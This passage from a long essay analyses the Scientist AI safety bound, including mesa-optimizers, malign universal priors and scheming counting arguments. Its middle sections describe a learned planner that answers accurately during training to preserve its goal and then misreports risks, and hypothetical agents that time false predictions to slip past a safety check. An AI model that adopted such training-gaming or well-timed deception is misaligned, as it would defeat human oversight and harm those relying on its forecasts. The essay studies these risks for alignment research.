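exp(K_B(t) + K_B^μ + ln N_H − d_B Ψ_B).

Multiplying C_bad by R_shell may combine the worst enrichment in one band with the worst initial share in another. The new four-term bound avoids this by treating each band separately.

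| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| d_B Ψ_B | How rare a given harmful pattern is among predictors spread evenly over the band |
| ln N_H | How many different patterns would cause the harm |
| K_B^μ | How much random initialization favours dangerous predictors, compared with an even spread |
| K_B(t) | How much training favours dangerous predictors through features that affect its updates |

Only d_B Ψ_B lowers the bound, apart from the initialization term, which may be negative. For instance, a newly initialized predictor whose answers are all near 50 percent is far from the very low risk estimates that a dangerous predictor needs.

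The paper works out d_B Ψ_B for an idealised case. Treat each predictor as a point in a space with one dimension per query, where the coordinate in each dimension is the deviation on that query. Suppose that predictors with equal loss lie on a sphere around the target and are spread evenly over it. Of the d dimensions, m are relevant to the harm. A predictor's score v is the share of its total squared deviation that falls in those m dimensions, and the average score is r = m/d. If a dangerous predictor needs a score of at least v, and v is above r, the share of predictors that qualify is at most

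exp(−(d/2) · [v ln(v/r) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − r))]).

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence from earlier, applied to the probabilities v and r.

With one million dimensions, of which 10,000 are relevant to the harm, the average score is 0.01. If the required score is 0.02, a dangerous predictor needs twice the usual concentration of error. The divergence is 0.003914, and multiplying it by 500,000 gives 1,957, so the bound is e⁻¹⁹⁵⁷, or about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. Even twice the average is extremely unlikely because a random point in so many dimensions almost always scores close to the average. But the bound is sensitive to the required score. It rises to 0.37 at a required score of 0.0102 and gives no protection at 0.01 or below.

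The required score depends on the loss. Suppose the harm takes 10,000 judgments that each put a 20 percent risk at 0.9 percent, as in the chatbot calculation above. The squared deviation is 0.0365 per query and 365 in total. An average Brier score that weights all one million queries equally gives the following figures.

| Average excess Brier score | Total squared deviation | Required share | Bound is e⁻ˣ, with x = |
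|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 36% | 515,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 3.6% | 10,500 |
| 0.02 | 20,000 | 1.8% | 1,400 |
| 0.04 | 40,000 | 0.9% | no bound |

This supports the claim by Bengio and colleagues that accuracy and safety go together. The more accurate the predictor, the larger the share of its remaining error the harmful pattern would have to make up. In the bottom row, ordinary errors are already big enough for the harm, and a dangerous predictor differs from a harmless one only in the direction of its errors. The score does not depend on direction, so the calculation understates how rare dangerous predictors are. On an idealised sphere, the probability that all 10,000 errors are underestimates is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about e⁻⁶⁹³¹.

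The table gives less support to Bengio and colleagues' claim that the rarity comes from the vast number of possible queries, which makes d enormous. In this idealised case, the rarity comes from how many errors the harm takes and how large they are compared with ordinary errors, and unrelated queries contribute almost nothing. Adding queries at the same average loss also increases the total squared deviation, so the harmful pattern needs a smaller share of it. With 100 million queries instead of one million, the required score in the worked example falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, and the exponent stays near 1,930.

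That matters because the terms that raise the bound may also grow with m, the number of harm-relevant dimensions. Bengio and colleagues expect both ln N_H and K_B(t) to be at most proportional to m, but give no constant. If each is a tenth of a nat per dimension, together they add 2,000 to the exponent and more than cancel the 1,957. At an average excess of 0.001, the margin is wide enough to absorb far larger additions.

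### Flat directions

Real predictors with equal loss need not lie on a sphere, because the loss may rise steeply when some answers change and slowly when others do. Predictors can be much further from the target at the same loss in directions where it rises slowly. According to the paper, d_B Ψ_B can collapse if harm-relevant deviations lie mostly along those directions.

It doesn't take much flatness to change the result. In the worked example, suppose the loss is a quarter as steep along the 10,000 harm-relevant dimensions as along the rest. Predictors in the band then typically have four times the squared deviation in those dimensions, and the average score rises from 1 percent to 3.9 percent. Nearly all of them exceed the required 2 percent, so dangerous predictors could still be rare only if most of these predictors' errors point in harmless directions.

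The BERT experiment by D'Amour and colleagues is a reason to take this seriously. Versions of the model differed in how much they relied on gender across many questions. The probability of such a pattern was plainly higher than one in 10⁸⁵⁰, though a pattern serving an unusual goal might not appear as readily. Bengio and colleagues reply that if the training loss heavily penalises the deviations a dangerous predictor needs, it will rise steeply in the harmful directions rather than stay flat. Whether the loss penalises them that heavily depends on how developers design and weight it.

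### What training can respond to

Dangerous predictors could start with a very small share and still be a risk if training could lead to them. Training regularly reaches predictors that are almost impossible to find by chance. Someone who answered a million yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get them all right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Training can approach a perfect score on learnable questions because each better answer improves the loss. Predictors in the same band have nearly the same loss, so the loss value can't single out the dangerous ones, though other features might.

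Bengio and colleagues include gradients, the curvature of the loss, the remaining errors and the internal state of the training algorithm among these features. K_B(t) is the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which any value of these features raises the chance that a predictor is dangerous. Suppose one predictor in a billion in some band is dangerous, but one in 1,000 of those with unusually low curvature is. Low curvature then raises the chance by a factor of one million, so K_B(t) is at least 13.8. If training strongly favours low curvature, it will also make dangerous predictors more likely, even if no training signal refers to harm.

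The reply is that any such correlation would be accidental. No feature labels a predictor as dangerous, and consequence-invariant training excludes the most obvious source of a label, a reward for the outcome itself. Bengio and colleagues add that K_B(t) is a worst-case measure, while safety depends on the average extra weight that training gives to dangerous predictors, which may be much smaller. They also propose testing whether the features predict membership in stand-in dangerous sets.

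This reply gives a good reason to expect less enrichment than under training that rewards outcomes, but no estimate of how much less. The bound also assumes that all reweighting within a band works through the listed features, and that nothing else about a predictor affects how likely training is to produce it. Consequence-invariance therefore rules out one way C_bad could be large, and the claim that the other ways contribute little is plausible but unproven.

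### If training converged

For readers who reject the enrichment condition, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result. If the predictor's answers approach the target's with enough computation, the safety check's decisions approach those it would make with the target. If the target is safe behind that check, the trained predictor's excess risk is at most A_safe in the limit. This argument needs neither C_bad nor R_shell.

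Because the check is a yes-or-no rule, a tiny error can change the decision when the target's estimate is exactly at the threshold, no matter how long training continues. A safety margin around the threshold would deal with most such cases.

The larger limitation is that the limit result covers the endpoint of training, but developers stop at some finite point. A related result in the paper concerns confident errors. At one setting, these are cases where the predictor gives a probability below 1 percent and the target gives one above 2 percent. In the safety variant, this kind of error lets a forbidden action through. If the predictor converges to the target on the queries it receives in deployment, the share of queries with such errors goes to zero, but some may remain at any finite stage. The main theorem is an attempt to cover the finite stages as well.

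### Objections and replies

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of an earlier harm bound by Bengio and others, points out that no theorem about training can stop someone from building an agent around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can pursue goals even if its predictor does not. They want those goals written in explicit code that people can audit, and they treat the safety of such systems as a separate problem. *AI Safety* similarly proposes independent verification and operational controls around the predictor. The objection concerns the safety of the whole system more than bias in the predictor, since an agent could do harm with perfectly accurate forecasts.

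Competition may push developers toward predictors that can search, run experiments and use tools, since these may be more useful than predictors that only answer questions. Bengio and colleagues allow tool use when it improves the current answer. If a learned component chooses the tools, they would judge it by whether it reduces the training loss. But if developers instead train the predictor on feedback from its own actions in the world, the argument no longer applies, because such feedback creates the kind of pressure that consequence-invariance is meant to exclude.

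Bengio and colleagues set aside deliberate misuse, hostile queries, and data or priors that someone has engineered to make the target itself harmful. Their theorem covers a single predictor and does not address several that interact. Their accuracy results describe what happens as data and computation grow, without corrections for finite amounts. Most importantly for the question of bias, they have not formally shown that R_shell is small for any specific harm. LawZero states that the chance of a dangerous predictor is extremely small, but its announcement makes clear that this holds only under the paper's assumptions.

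One objection is that a predictor might represent a risk correctly and still report a low probability. This is a case of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it internally represents as true. The design includes a component called the Explainer, which proposes reasons in ordinary language. The predictor assigns each reason a probability and uses those probabilities in its final answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden goal would therefore either show up in the explanations or require a coherent pattern of errors, which the theorem already accounts for. They concede that the predictor could hold beliefs in an internal form that its explanations cannot express.

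## The case that one learned goal could use it

Suppose the last step of an otherwise accurate predictor subtracts 3.3 from the log-odds of every harm estimate. A 20 percent risk then comes out as 0.9 percent, which is below the 1 percent threshold. Subtracting that one number produces all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example.

Defenders of the single-goal view expect coordinated errors to come from something inside the predictor that affects many answers together. A constant offset would be easy to notice and correct, so they worry more about a goal, which could produce errors that serve it on some queries without changing the other answers.

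### One cause for many errors

The estimate of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ for the chatbot assumed independent errors. Suppose instead that one in a million predictors within a loss band has a feature that lowers every harm estimate enough to cause the error, while the others still have an independent 1 percent chance of making each error.

| Errors the harm needs | Dangerous share if all errors are independent | Dangerous share with the common cause |
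|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in a million |

The share of predictors that are dangerous stays at one in a million or more, however many errors it takes to cause the harm. Checking how often predictors make each individual error would not reveal the difference, because that rate is about 1 percent in both columns. With that rate alone, anywhere from zero to 1 percent of predictors could make all 10,000 errors.

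The definitions in the appendix by Bengio and colleagues allow for a common cause behind many deviations. The relevant dimension is the effective number of independent deviations required for the harm, which a common cause could reduce from 10,000 to one. Their sphere calculation leaves out such causes, although in a real network one weight affects many answers.

The same fact helps training remove a crude common cause. If one weight produces 10,000 errors in the same direction, each error pushes the weight back the same way. Bengio and colleagues also require training to give safety-relevant queries at least a minimum share of the total weight. If that share is 1 percent, and the predictor understates a 20 percent risk as 0.9 percent on all those queries, the average loss rises by 0.0045 nats, which is large enough for training to respond to easily.

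A common cause is therefore more likely to survive if it is selective. A fixed list of exceptions would take a lot of space, since specifying 10,000 queries out of a million takes about 81,000 bits. A goal combined with a model of the world could replace the list with a short rule, such as "answer accurately unless another answer would help supplier A and nobody will check." The rule is in the weights, so it applies to every query without the queries having to communicate. Bengio and colleagues point out that their predictor keeps no memory between queries, which blocks strategies that depend on memory, but a fixed rule like this doesn't need any.

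Symmetry protects against some goals less than others. Training that treats suppliers A and B alike would produce goals favouring each equally often. But Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and gain power. Many different goals could then benefit from the failure of the same safety check, and their chances of being learned would add up. The single-goal view is therefore more worrying in the safety variant than in the purchasing example.

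### Learned optimizers

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described one way such a goal could arise in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if the model itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) restates the argument for a network trained to imitate people, then tries to refute it. Michael Cohen also co-wrote the Scientist AI paper. Applied to a predictor, the argument runs as follows.

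1. Training adjusts a network's weights until the program they implement fits the recorded answers.
2. One program that fits works out each answer and reports it. In another, a planning component with its own goal decides what to report.
3. The planner has a correct model of its situation. It runs on a computer, its answers in training affect its weights, and its answers after training affect the world.
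4. The planner therefore reports accurately during training, so that its weights and its goal survive.
5. Conclusion: the two programs fit the training data equally well, so training might produce the second, which could deviate once training is over.

In this form the argument needs no slack on the training queries, because the two programs have the same loss on all of them. Slack makes the planner's task easier, since it then has to match the target only closely enough that training doesn't replace the planner. If it mistakes one scored query in 100,000 for an unscored one and understates a 20 percent risk as 0.9 percent, the average loss rises by only 0.0000045 nats.

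Hubinger and colleagues argued that this could happen, but did not claim it was the more likely result. Cohen and Hutter add that the examples in that work come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. The argument needs a separate reason to expect a planner in a system that learns only to predict.

Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a predictor might learn the goal of predicting accurately. Good prediction sometimes requires choices about what to attend to and which thoughts to pursue, and a component that makes those choices well might have that goal. Control over the world would help it predict accurately. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component only needs to model how its choices affect the computation it is part of. A model in which those choices also affect the outside world is more complicated, and nothing the component has observed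 requires it. The component may model much of the outside world without modelling its own influence there.

They reply to premise 3 in much the same way. They argue that a component helps the network only through its answer to the current query, so training does not reward it for modeling anything past the next weight update. This reply is less convincing for the Scientist AI design, whose safety check queries the predictor about what would happen if the program released a given answer. Training on such queries does reward an accurate model of how the predictor's answers affect the world. A planner would still have to connect that model to its own choices.

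Bengio and colleagues also cite studies in which current language models detected that they were being evaluated, and possibly that they were being trained. These studies show that networks can acquire this knowledge. But they provide little evidence about how often a predictor trained on a fixed record would develop it, because language models learn from human text, including text about AI, and often also go through reinforcement learning.

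Cohen and Hutter's other reply concerns premise 4. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve an accurate answer that another part of the network has computed. A component that always approves would do this equally well, and the planner's weights would be more useful for something else. The planner can't protect those weights, since each update changes a great many of them and it can only choose whether to approve. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to name the subjects of images and the artists in audio files. If the audio training stops, the network gradually loses its ability to name artists as its weights adapt to the image task.

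They say this argument is not conclusive and gets more complicated when different parts of a network share weights. It also leaves open how fast training would erode the planner. If the planner's approval passes through a standard S-shaped function with an output s between 0 and 1, the function's slope is s(1 − s), so at s = 0.999 the planner receives only about 0.4 percent of the correction it would receive at s = 0.5. Whether training removes the planner may therefore depend on how long training lasts and what other pressures act on the planner's weights.

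*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* objects to this way of replying. It treats the arguments of Hubinger and colleagues as illustrations, so answering each one does not show that learned optimizers won't arise. The objection is fair because Cohen and Hutter's replies are not a proof, but they still make this particular route seem less likely, especially when training never rewards outcomes.

### Agents among the simple hypotheses

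Paul Christiano proposed a different route in a 2016 essay. It starts from the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s as an ideal of prediction. The prior includes every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that changing the programming language changes the lengths of the shortest programs by at most a constant. Nobody can compute the prior exactly, but it shows what could follow from a preference for simple explanations.

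Cohen's 2021 *Response to What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like* quotes a story from Christiano's essay. A civilisation spreads through its universe and discovers that its physics are extremely simple, perhaps simple enough to run on a Turing machine (an idealised computer) with only 22 states. Its members realise that a program this short would get considerable weight in someone else's universal prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the core of the argument, which is that many programs contain agents with preferences, and those agents have a reason to influence the predictions.

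1. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Those beings can work out that a predictor elsewhere may count the program simulating them among its hypotheses.
3. They can broadcast sequences of data, chosen from simulated worlds in which predictions matter. Some of these sequences will match what the predictor has seen so far.
4. At an important moment, they broadcast a false continuation that serves their interests.
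5. A program that produces such a broadcast is about as short as the honest explanation of the data, or shorter.
6. Conclusion: the predictor gives the false continuation substantial probability.

The broadcast only has to match the data until the moment that matters, and while it matches, its program loses no weight relative to the truth. Small mismatches before then would lower the program's weight slightly but wouldn't necessarily eliminate it.

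The bias here is in the target distribution, so a predictor that matched this posterior exactly would have zero excess loss and still repeat the false continuation. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. They say that if such a model came to dominate, people could find it by asking for explanations of the data, and it would raise the predicted risk of harm, so the check would withhold more answers. This argument works for a hypothesis that describes a malicious agent acting in our world, but less well for Christiano's beings, who choose the data and so could also choose what their program predicts about harm.

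*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* finds the same pattern in both arguments. In each, the learning process's inductive bias (its preference among solutions that fit the data) favours power-seeking agents, which predict correctly in training and then deviate when conditions change in deployment. Both arguments therefore depend on whether the bias really favours such agents.

For the universal prior, Cohen and Hutter argue that it does not. They compare three explanations of the same data.

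| Explanation | What the program has to describe |
|---|---|
| Ordinary world | How our world works, and where in it the data come from |
| Sampled world | What makes a world important and exploitable, which such world ours is, and where in it the data come from |
| Broadcasting beings | Beings who sample important and exploitable worlds and broadcast from them, which world they sampled, and where in it the data come from |

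Cohen and Hutter think the third program is longer than the second. Intelligent beings would not necessarily set up such broadcasts, because the scheme is impractical and its benefit is remote and impossible to verify. Christiano had suggested that the beings could save some of the bits needed to specify where in the world the data come from. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings need those bits too, since they have to pick out the right location. The remaining disagreement is over whether describing what makes a prediction important takes more bits than describing a simple universe whose inhabitants could work it out for themselves, and nobody has measured either length.

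They also argue that if the third explanation were simplest, we should believe it about our own observations. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of AI alignment, made a related point, which she later marked as mistaken, in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post by Cohen. Christiano replied that the simplest algorithm that predicts well on a given computer may reason about which parts of reality are important, which would not be evidence that reality itself works that way.

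### What counting arguments count

These arguments describe how a goal-directed predictor could arise, and counting arguments are attempts to estimate how likely that is. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses two counting arguments about schemers, which are models that do well in training in order to gain power later. In the strict version, few goals make a model value good training performance for its own sake, but a great many long-term goals could make it perform well as a means to power. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to be a schemer, so the possibility deserves significant weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it.

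Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show neural networks cannot generalise. Suppose a network learns the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and then faces 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer the new questions, all consistent with the training data, and only one gets every answer right. If every set of answers were equally likely, the network would do no better than chance. Trained networks often do far better, so treating every set as equally likely is a bad way to predict what training produces.

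Hubinger answered that a counting argument should count programs or weight settings rather than patterns of answers, and should favour simpler programs. Counting this way explains why networks generalise, but it doesn't settle whether agents are common among the simple programs.

Belrose and Pope's criticism also applies to the multiplication that Bengio and colleagues used as an illustration. If deviations on different queries were independent, learning to correct one would give no information about the others.

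| What is counted | Weight of each item | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Equal | Schemers outnumber other models |
| Patterns of answers | Equal | Coordinated errors are extremely rare, but so is generalisation |
| Programs | Halved for each extra bit | Depends on how many bits the agent adds |
| Weight settings | Chance at random initialization | Gives R_shell, whose size is unknown |
| Weight settings | Chance after training | Gives the risk itself, also unknown |

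Under the third measure, an agent program 20 bits longer than the honest program has about a millionth of its weight, and one 100 bits shorter has about 10³⁰ times its weight. We might expect the agent program to be longer, because an agent imitating the target has to compute the target's answers and also decide when to deviate from them. The agent program would then contain the honest program as one part.

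However, part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and run it. An agent that discovers how to predict might therefore take fewer bits to describe than what it discovers. A counterargument is that the discovery method would also work without the agent's goal, so a program of about the same length could predict without serving that goal. The dispute is about whether the ability to discover good predictions can be separated from a goal without making the program much longer.

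### Paying for deviations

Even an agent that starts with a large share of the weight has to pay for each scored deviation. For a Bayesian predictor there is an exact limit on the total. Suppose the predictor mixes hypotheses i with prior weights wᵢ, and one of them is the truth, with weight w. If hypothesis i gives a sequence of outcomes x the probability Pᵢ(x), then the mixture gives it

M(x) = Σ wᵢPᵢ(x) ≥ w · P_true(x).

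Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln P_true(x) + ln(1/w).

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so −ln M(x) is the mixture's total log loss and −ln P_true(x) is the true distribution's. The mixture's expected total loss therefore exceeds the true distribution's by at most ln(1/w), regardless of the sequence's length or what the other hypotheses contain. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* gives a related result for deterministic sequences, bounding the number of wrong predictions by a multiple of the sequence's complexity.

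If the truth takes 1,000 bits to describe, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the limit is 693 nats. Reporting a 20 percent risk as 0.1 percent adds 0.88 nats of loss, so the predictor could make about 790 such misreports in total. The chatbot harm, at about 4,500 nats, would exceed the limit unless the truth took at least 6,500 bits to describe.

This limit is much tighter than a cap on average loss, which allows more total deviation with every further query. The Bayesian limit allows only 693 nats in total, however many queries there are. Defenders of the no-pressure view can therefore argue that even a perfectly coordinated agent would eventually run out of influence on scored queries.

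### What the limit leaves open

The total doesn't measure how much each deviation achieves. In the purchasing example, supplier A gained 5,000 contracts a year from close calls. The log loss on those calls is only about 8.3 nats a year, so 693 nats would allow 83 years of favouritism. A predictor could also concentrate the whole loss in a few irreversible decisions.

The limit also doesn't restrict when the deviations happen. Suppose ordinary data have eliminated every hypothesis except the truth and an agent whose program is 100 bits shorter. As long as the agent predicts exactly as the truth does, it keeps its lead of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or 69 nats, even after a billion perfect answers. It could then start misreporting, and if each misreport reduced its lead by 0.88 nats, it could make about 79 of them before the truth became equally probable.

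The truth may also take far more than 1,000 bits to describe. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Christiano guessed that the correct model of a human would have a prior weight below 2^(−10¹⁴). At that weight, the limit would allow 79 trillion misreports. Cohen replied that ordinary errors would use up most of that total. He expected that if the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses with more initial weight than the truth would predict it wrongly and drop out. Later, the important quantity would be the ratio of the surviving agents' weight to the truth's weight.

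Two of the assumptions are more serious. The first is that every relevant answer is scored, so the derivation doesn't limit misreports on unscored queries. The second is that the predictor keeps all its hypotheses and updates their probabilities exactly. If it follows only the most probable hypothesis, each one that fails can be replaced by another that also fails. Cohen notes that the limit on errors then grows with 1/w instead of ln(1/w). If the truth takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit rises from hundreds of misreports to about 10³⁰¹ errors.

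Christiano thinks searching for a neural network is like searching for a single best hypothesis. A trained network's answers could still approximate those of a mixture of hypotheses, which is the aim of the Scientist AI design. But until someone shows that training produces such a network, we can't assume that the limit of 693 nats applies to real networks.

### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

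Cohen's post proposed a way to block well-timed deviations without first identifying which hypotheses are agents. The post announced *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which presents the first finite error bounds for an agent acting in general environments. The method imitates a human demonstrator in a world that never resets, so mistakes can have lasting effects. It gives each action less probability than its leading hypotheses do, and asks the human with the remaining probability.

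Suppose there are two leading hypotheses and two possible actions. One hypothesis gives the actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. If the imitator uses the lower number for each action, it takes each with probability 0.1 and asks the human with probability 0.8. If both hypotheses give 0.9 and 0.1, it never asks. If a hypothesis predicts the human well for years and then assigns high probability to a disastrous action, the imitator asks for help, as long as a hypothesis that still predicts the human correctly is also among the leaders.

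If an event would have been very unlikely with the human acting throughout, the theorem puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator acting instead. The imitator's requests for help also become less and less frequent. Like the Bayesian limit, the theorem requires the true model of the human to have some prior weight.

Christiano's main objection was that the imitator would have to ask too many questions. Suppose there are N equally plausible hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one unknown decision, all the bad hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis objects to the correct action while the rest endorse it. The imitator cannot tell which lone objection is right, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows with N, or with 1/w, which would be hopeless for a correct hypothesis that takes 1,000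 bits to describe.

Cohen agreed that his proven bound was no better than this, but called the example preposterous as a model of the real world. He expected many agents to deviate at similar times, because some moments offer much more influence than others. One question could then expose a large group of them. He also argued that agents with different goals need different false predictions, so they can't simply combine their weight on the same one.

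Kosoy sketched a more efficient method for a human who always acts predictably and has two possible actions. It assumes that the true hypothesis has at least some minimum weight and that malign hypotheses have a combined weight of at most ε. The program adds up the weight behind each action and acts only if one leads by more than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis supports the other. Otherwise, it asks the human. When the lead is larger than ε, the malign hypotheses cannot have decided the result.

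At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Once only about ε/δ hypotheses are left, each question eliminates at least one of them. The total is therefore roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, or about 110 when ε is one in 1,000 and δ is one in 100,000.

Christiano accepted this result for predictable humans and Bayesian predictors, but saw a significant probability that the ratio ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, in which case the program would need about 10³⁰ questions. Even a moderate ratio could require a lot of compute, because an efficient system would probably run one hypothesis most of the time, while this method has to keep ε/δ of them running.

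## How much room trained predictors have

The arguments so far used hypothetical excess losses such as 0.001 or 0.01 nats. Estimates for real language models are higher, often above 0.1 nats per token. These estimates set an upper limit on the room for bias, because they also include the loss from everything the model has failed to learn.

### Splitting the loss

The curve that researchers usually fit to estimate the floor depends on both the size of a model and the amount of its training text:

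L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) gives the standard reading of the three terms. E is the floor, the entropy of natural text. The second term is the penalty for using a finite model, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite sample and stopping before convergence. The last two terms together are the reducible part of the loss. If E is right, they are the excess loss.

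The best-known fit comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which also introduced a model called Chinchilla. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives the 2022 fit as

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849.

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who wrote the 2024 paper, then refitted the formula to 240 data points from the original work and got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

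Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The two fits split its loss as follows, in nats per token.

| Fit | Floor | Due to model size | Due to limited data | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 |
| 2024 | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.157 |

Under Pinsker's inequality, either figure would allow next-token probabilities to be off by around 30 percentage points on average. But the excess is almost a third smaller under the second fit, even though the model is the same.

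The 2022 paper also overstated its precision. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 data points from a published chart and recomputed the confidence interval for an exponent that determines how to divide computing power between model size and data. The interval was about 0.045 wide, compared with roughly 0.001 in the original. The narrow interval reappears if each repeat of the fit uses a common shortcut, starting from the answer already found.

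### Where the floor is

Later work has not settled the value of the floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* measured 77 public models and 98 small character-level ones on web text from August 2026. It estimated the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. Its figures imply a loss of about 0.42 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on this text, so that model's excess is between 0.08 and 0.16 nats per byte. The plausible range for the floor is more than twice as wide as the 0.031 excess the paper estimated for Kimi-K2-Base on other text.

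The fitted floor also depends on which models the researchers use. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolated the losses of four model families on C4, a standard collection of web pages, and found floors ranging from 0.71 bits per character for DCLM to 0.84 for Qwen. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a higher "irreducible" loss for diffusion models, which fill in masked text, than for ordinary models that predict the next token. The entropy of a text does not depend on the model predicting it, so some of these floors must include error that a better model or training method could remove.

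Even with the models fixed, several curves can fit the same losses. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of training runs, including those for Llama 3. They then searched for other values of the curve's five constants that matched the data at least as well. For a given target loss far beyond the observed range, the computing power required differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves. This is the Rashomon effect again, here in the curve researchers use to judge how close a model is to optimal. The earlier the curve flattens, the higher the floor and the smaller the excess loss it implies.

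### Mostly ignorance

A model that never learned which suppliers went bankrupt last year will have excess loss on every question about them, without favouring anyone in particular. Most of the reducible loss in language models seems to be of this kind.

For a perfectly calibrated predictor, the excess loss equals the information about the answer that is in the question but missing from the prediction. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* therefore tested how far real models are from calibration. The researchers fitted corrections that used a model's probabilities but not the text, and measured how much they reduced the loss on new text. For the character-level models, the best corrections removed less than 1 percent of the estimated reducible loss. For 45 public models, the reduction was less than 0.34 percent of the total loss. A better correction might remove more,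 but these results suggest that the excess loss comes mainly from missing information, rather than from models being consistently too confident or too cautious.

That does not rule out a bias between groups, which calibration can miss. If a predictor gives 0.50 for every question, but the target is 0.48 for supplier A's half of the questions and 0.52 for supplier B's, it favours A, and no correction based on its probabilities alone would detect that. A bias that added 0.001 nats to the loss would also be only half a percent of an excess of 0.2 nats. The total excess therefore limits how large the bias can be, but is almost no evidence of whether there is one.

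### Forecasting scores

Forecasts of real events are closer to the purchasing example, since most have yes-or-no answers. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the rest come from data series such as share prices.

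Shifting every answer by a constant d adds d² to the Brier score, so a gap of 0.01 equals the effect of shifting every answer by 10 percentage points. The table converts three published gaps this way.

| Comparison | Brier gap | Equivalent constant shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: GPT-4.5 behind superforecasters | 0.020 | 14 points |
| Early 2026: best AI systems behind superforecasters | 0.017 | 13 points |
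| August 2026, market questions only: Cassi AI's system ahead of superforecasters | 0.005 | 7 points |

The first gap comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, and the second from *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. By July 2026, the institute could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty.

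The August figures come from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), which compares forecasters with the market price. Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 better. After a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once, none was significantly better than the market and 442 were significantly worse.

AI systems and top human forecasters are also close in other contests. In September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate Metaculus contest, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on the contest's own scale, a margin far too small to be significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second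 quarter of 2025.

These results don't show that any forecaster's answers are shifted by 7 or 14 points. A uniform shift that large would be easy to spot, and ordinary ignorance can affect scores by as much. Dominus compared market prices on the day forecasts were due with prices from ten days earlier. The newer prices scored better by 0.0076, about the difference a constant shift of 9 points would make. Matching superforecasters also doesn't establish that a predictor's excess loss is small, since nobody knows how far superforecasters are from the best possible forecast.

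### What an average hides

Excess loss can also be concentrated in a small fraction of queries. Bengio and colleagues require safety-relevant queries to carry some minimum share of the loss weight. If their share is 1 percent and the predictor is exact on all other queries, an overall excess of 0.001 nats allows an average excess of 0.1 nats on safety-relevant queries. Reporting a 20 percent risk as 0.1 percent adds 0.88 nats, so the predictor could do this on about one in nine safety-relevant queries.

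If a predictor's overall excess loss is L nats per query and safety-relevant queries carry a share s of the total weight, its excess loss on those queries can average at most L/s nats. The table gives the largest fraction of those queries on which a predictor could make that misreport.

| Overall excess (nats) | Safety weight 0.1% | Safety weight 1% | Safety weight 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 11% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
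| 0.001 | all | 11% | 1.1% |
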